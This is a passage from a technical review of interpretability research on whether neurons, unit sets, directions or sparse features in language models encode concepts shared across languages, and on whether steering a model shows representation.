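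Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they used the MLP's output, after W₂ has mixed the neurons together. Circuits made of neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of those outputs. However, the task is narrow. The other neurons are held at their average values, which still supply whatever the test sentences have in common, so the 200 neurons in the circuit only need to distinguish singular from plural.

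The second test involved something closer to a concept. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The researchers found 257 neurons with a large estimated effect on the answer and picked out 23 with informative descriptions, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Rescaling just one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of 50 such questions.

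This single neuron has a real effect, but it seems to control a step in answering the question, not the idea of Austin or Texas. The "say Austin" group is less tidy and includes a neuron whose description is words ending in "un". The groups for the words "capital" and "state" each contain a neuron described as English-specific and another described as multilingual. So even within one small circuit, some neurons appear to respond to the English word and others to its meaning.

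#### Learned sets of 4 to 32 units

In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest set of units they could change to make a model perform a task, such as translating a word into French, without instructions or examples. They compared each unit's activation on prompts with ten solved examples and on prompts with none, and estimated how much moving it towards its ten-example value would help. Starting with the most promising units, they repeatedly adjusted which ones to change and by how much.

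With 64 units, average accuracy was 86 to 98 per cent, depending on the model and type of task, compared with at most 28 per cent without intervention. In Qwen3 8B, 4 to 32 units were often enough. The repeated adjustment matters because units affect one another. Without it, 64 units gave 53 to 74 per cent.

Ernst and colleagues call these units neurons, but they are entries in the outputs of attention heads, not MLP neurons. No nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, so there is no obvious reason for a single entry to match a concept or task. If a few entries can still control a task, success with a small set is weaker evidence for natural units than it appears. A good control would rotate the outputs, as Bau and colleagues did with image units, so that each new entry mixes the original ones, and then run the same search. If the search still finds sets of 4 to 32 that control the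 task, the small sets are a product of the search method rather than of anything special about the original entries.

Steering open-ended writing took more units. The researchers steered Gemma 2 models towards 500 concepts each, and a judge model rated the text on the concept's presence, fluency and how well it followed the instruction. Sets of about 1,000 units scored as well as the largest sets tested. Sets of 64 scored lower, but about as well as some methods that change every dimension.

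The sets for different concepts also shared surprisingly many units. Among 150 text concepts that the larger model could express well, each with a set of 256 units, 81 units appeared in more than four-fifths of the sets. On average, at least a quarter of the units in a set came from these 81. The rest carried some information about meaning, since related concepts tended to have similar sets, much as in *ExpertLens*. If expert neurons have a similar common core, Spanish and Chinese lists would overlap even for unrelated concepts.

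### Choosing neurons by effect or by average precision

Average precision asks how well a neuron's activation sorts sentences. Effect-based methods usually estimate

effect ≈ Δa × ∂m/∂a

where Δa is how much the neuron's activation rises when the concept is present, and ∂m/∂a is how much the output measure m changes for each unit of activation. For lead the metal, m could be the model's score for "zinc" minus its score for "podium". Three imaginary neurons show how far the two rankings can differ.

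| Neuron | Average precision | Δa | ∂m/∂a | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| detects the metal, but later layers ignore it | 0.99 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| detects metals in general | 0.80 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| promotes the vocabulary of chemistry | 0.60 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Ranking the neurons by average precision gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by estimated effect. This could be one reason clamping the most selective neuron failed while rescaling the "say a capital" neuron worked.

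Choosing neurons by effect has its own bias towards those that promote the words in the measure. If m were the score for the word "lead", the top neurons might promote it in either sense and fail the homograph test. The same bias could hide neurons that languages share. Ranking neurons by their effect on "plomo" and on "铅" will favour some that promote Spanish words and others that promote Chinese words, even if both languages use the same middle-layer neurons for the metal. The estimate also assumes that the effects of small changes predict the effects of large ones. In one of Ernst and colleagues' tests, some of the 16 units with the highest predicted benefit made the right answer less likely when the researchers changed them.

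The way researchers select neurons also affects what they conclude about the neurons' tuning. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to the size of a number. When they ranked neurons by how closely their activation followed a straight line, they found only neurons whose activation steadily rises or falls as the number grows. They found others when they allowed a curve, such as a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B whose activation peaks near 18. Ranking by average precision similarly misses neurons whose activation drops for a concept.

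Those number neurons are also some of the better evidence that individual neurons can respond to the same meaning in different written forms. The neuron that peaks near 18 responds almost identically to digits and number words, such as "17" and "seventeen", with a correlation of 0.96 between the two response curves. For peaked neurons in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the average correlation was between 0.59 and 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. It was lower in most of the Qwen models. The number words all come from one language, so the obvious extension is to add words from others, such as "diecisiete" and "十七".

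### Shared concepts in vectors, directions and features

Other units provide better evidence than neurons that languages share concepts in a form the model can use. Dumas and colleagues replaced whole vectors and found that averaging the vectors for one concept over several languages improved translation. They also gave the averaged vectors to a model that had to write a definition instead of a translation, and it could describe the concept. The vectors therefore carry information that is useful for more than one task. The intervention replaces everything at a position in one layer and all later ones, so it doesn't show how few neurons would be enough.

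A single direction can be enough for grammar. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, trained a direction a, of length 1, on pairs such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet". They then changed only that part of the model's vector:

b′ = b + (s·a − b·a)a

Here b and s are the vectors for the two sentences. If a captures grammatical number, the model should switch from "is" to "are". A direction learned in one language also shifted the choice in others, for example between "è" and "sono" in Italian. This held for three constructions in four models, with 15 languages in all. The directions had much less effect on unrelated constructions, or when the two possible answers were unrelated words such as "dog" and "run".

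Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. Boguraev and colleagues expected smaller models to share more across languages because they have less capacity, but found no overall effect of size. This is another reason to doubt that limited capacity causes the sharing.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using 30 million features from a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLPs with units that are rarely active. In the multilingual experiments, according to a reader's review of the paper, the researchers could separately swap the operation (from antonym to synonym), the word it applied to (from "small" to "hot") and the language. The synonym swap needed about four times the normal activation in every language, as we would expect if the same features are used in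 each. Harrasse and colleagues could also change the output language with a few features in the final layers.

Learned features have weaknesses that neurons don't. The second network reproduces the model imperfectly, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Boguraev and colleagues cite findings that these methods can produce interpretable features from untrained models, and that training the second network again gives different features.

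A smaller study, *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde, 2025), described concepts such as "author" in English and in machine-translated French or Chinese, then kept only the sparse autoencoder features active in both English and the translation. For short descriptions, the correlation between feature similarity and known matches between concepts rose from 0.09 in English alone to 0.39 with French and 0.33 with Chinese. For longer descriptions, it rose from 0.18 to 0.20 with French and 0.35 with Chinese. But these results are hard to interpret, since the features left for "author" had labels about numerical outputs and the letter "N". Comparing two English paraphrases in the same way would show how much of the gain comes from discarding unstable features, which can be done without translation.

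#### Do these results agree with the neuron studies?

Studies of single neurons, groups, directions and learned features agree that languages share a good deal inside a model, mostly in the middle layers, and that concept and language are partly separable, but they disagree about how much. In BLOOM-560M, two languages share only a sixth of their top 500 expert neurons, which seems too few for a shared concept, while an averaged vector works in any of several languages.

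The two findings are compatible if many neurons carry each concept about equally well. Suppose "earthquake" has a pool of 3,000 such neurons, all of them shared by Spanish and Chinese, and chance differences between sentences decide which 500 rank highest in each language. The expected overlap is

500 × 500 / 3,000 = 83

which is what Riemenschneider and Frank found on average. The languages would share the whole pool, although the lists share only a sixth. Wilam's lasting pool with a changing sample is the same picture over time. But 83 shared neurons and 417 that really are specific to each language would give the same overlap. Comparing lists from two halves of the Spanish sentences would distinguish these cases. An overlap of about 83 would point to a large pool, and one of about 400 to experts that really are specific to Spanish.

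### Does control show representation?

Suppose that some set of neurons, or some direction, reliably makes a model write about lead the metal in several languages. It is tempting to say that the model represents the metal there. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that this claims more than the experiment shows. Adding a direction v with strength α and watching the output change establishes that

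p(y | do(h := h + αv)) varies with α

where y is the output and h is the model's activations. In their terms, v is a control handle. The stronger claim is that v corresponds to a variable the model itself uses to get from its input to its output.

They give three reasons why a handle may not be such a variable. It may mix several concepts, it may be one of many handles that work equally well, and it may act through a shortcut that the model's ordinary computation never takes. Clamping raises the third worry in particular, because it can create unnatural activations. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them, although some of that may just be how researchers in the field phrase their claims.

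A neuron, direction or feature that steers the text may be enough for someone who only wants text about lead. But Joshi and colleagues argue that if it has no known connection to the model's computation, it may fail on new kinds of text without warning. Their argument also applies to the choice of sentences. If two properties always change together in the data, no method can show which one it has found. In OneSeC, the metal sense and the subject of chemistry nearly always change together, and replacing neurons with directions or features does not solve that problem.

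Their account is less convincing where it treats counterfactuals as largely unverifiable. A researcher can't give the same patient both a drug and no drug, but can run a model twice on the same prompt, changing only one neuron, and see what it would have written. It is harder to know that the change removed only the metal sense of "lead".

To close the gap, Joshi and colleagues ask for evidence that the effect transfers to new kinds of text, that it is specific to the concept, and ideally that the rest of the model's computation uses the changed value as it should. Lindsey and colleagues provide an example of the last kind. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California in the question about Dallas, Claude answered "Sacramento". Simply promoting words about California would explain that answer less well, because the model had to combine the new state with the request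 for a capital.

The equivalent for word senses would be to swap lead for gold. A researcher would find experts for both metals using Chinese sentences, give the model an English sentence about a lead pipe, and set the experts for both metals to the values they have in sentences about gold. The model should then answer "Au" instead of "Pb" when asked for the metal's chemical symbol, and say that the metal is yellow when asked about its colour in Spanish. The swap should not change how the model handles a sentence about a lead in a race. If the model starts mentioning gold but still gives "Pb" as the symbol, the neurons control its vocabulary, and something else represents which metal the pipe is made of. Repeating the swap with a direction, and with a random set of neurons changed by the same amount, would show whether the experts are a better unit than either.
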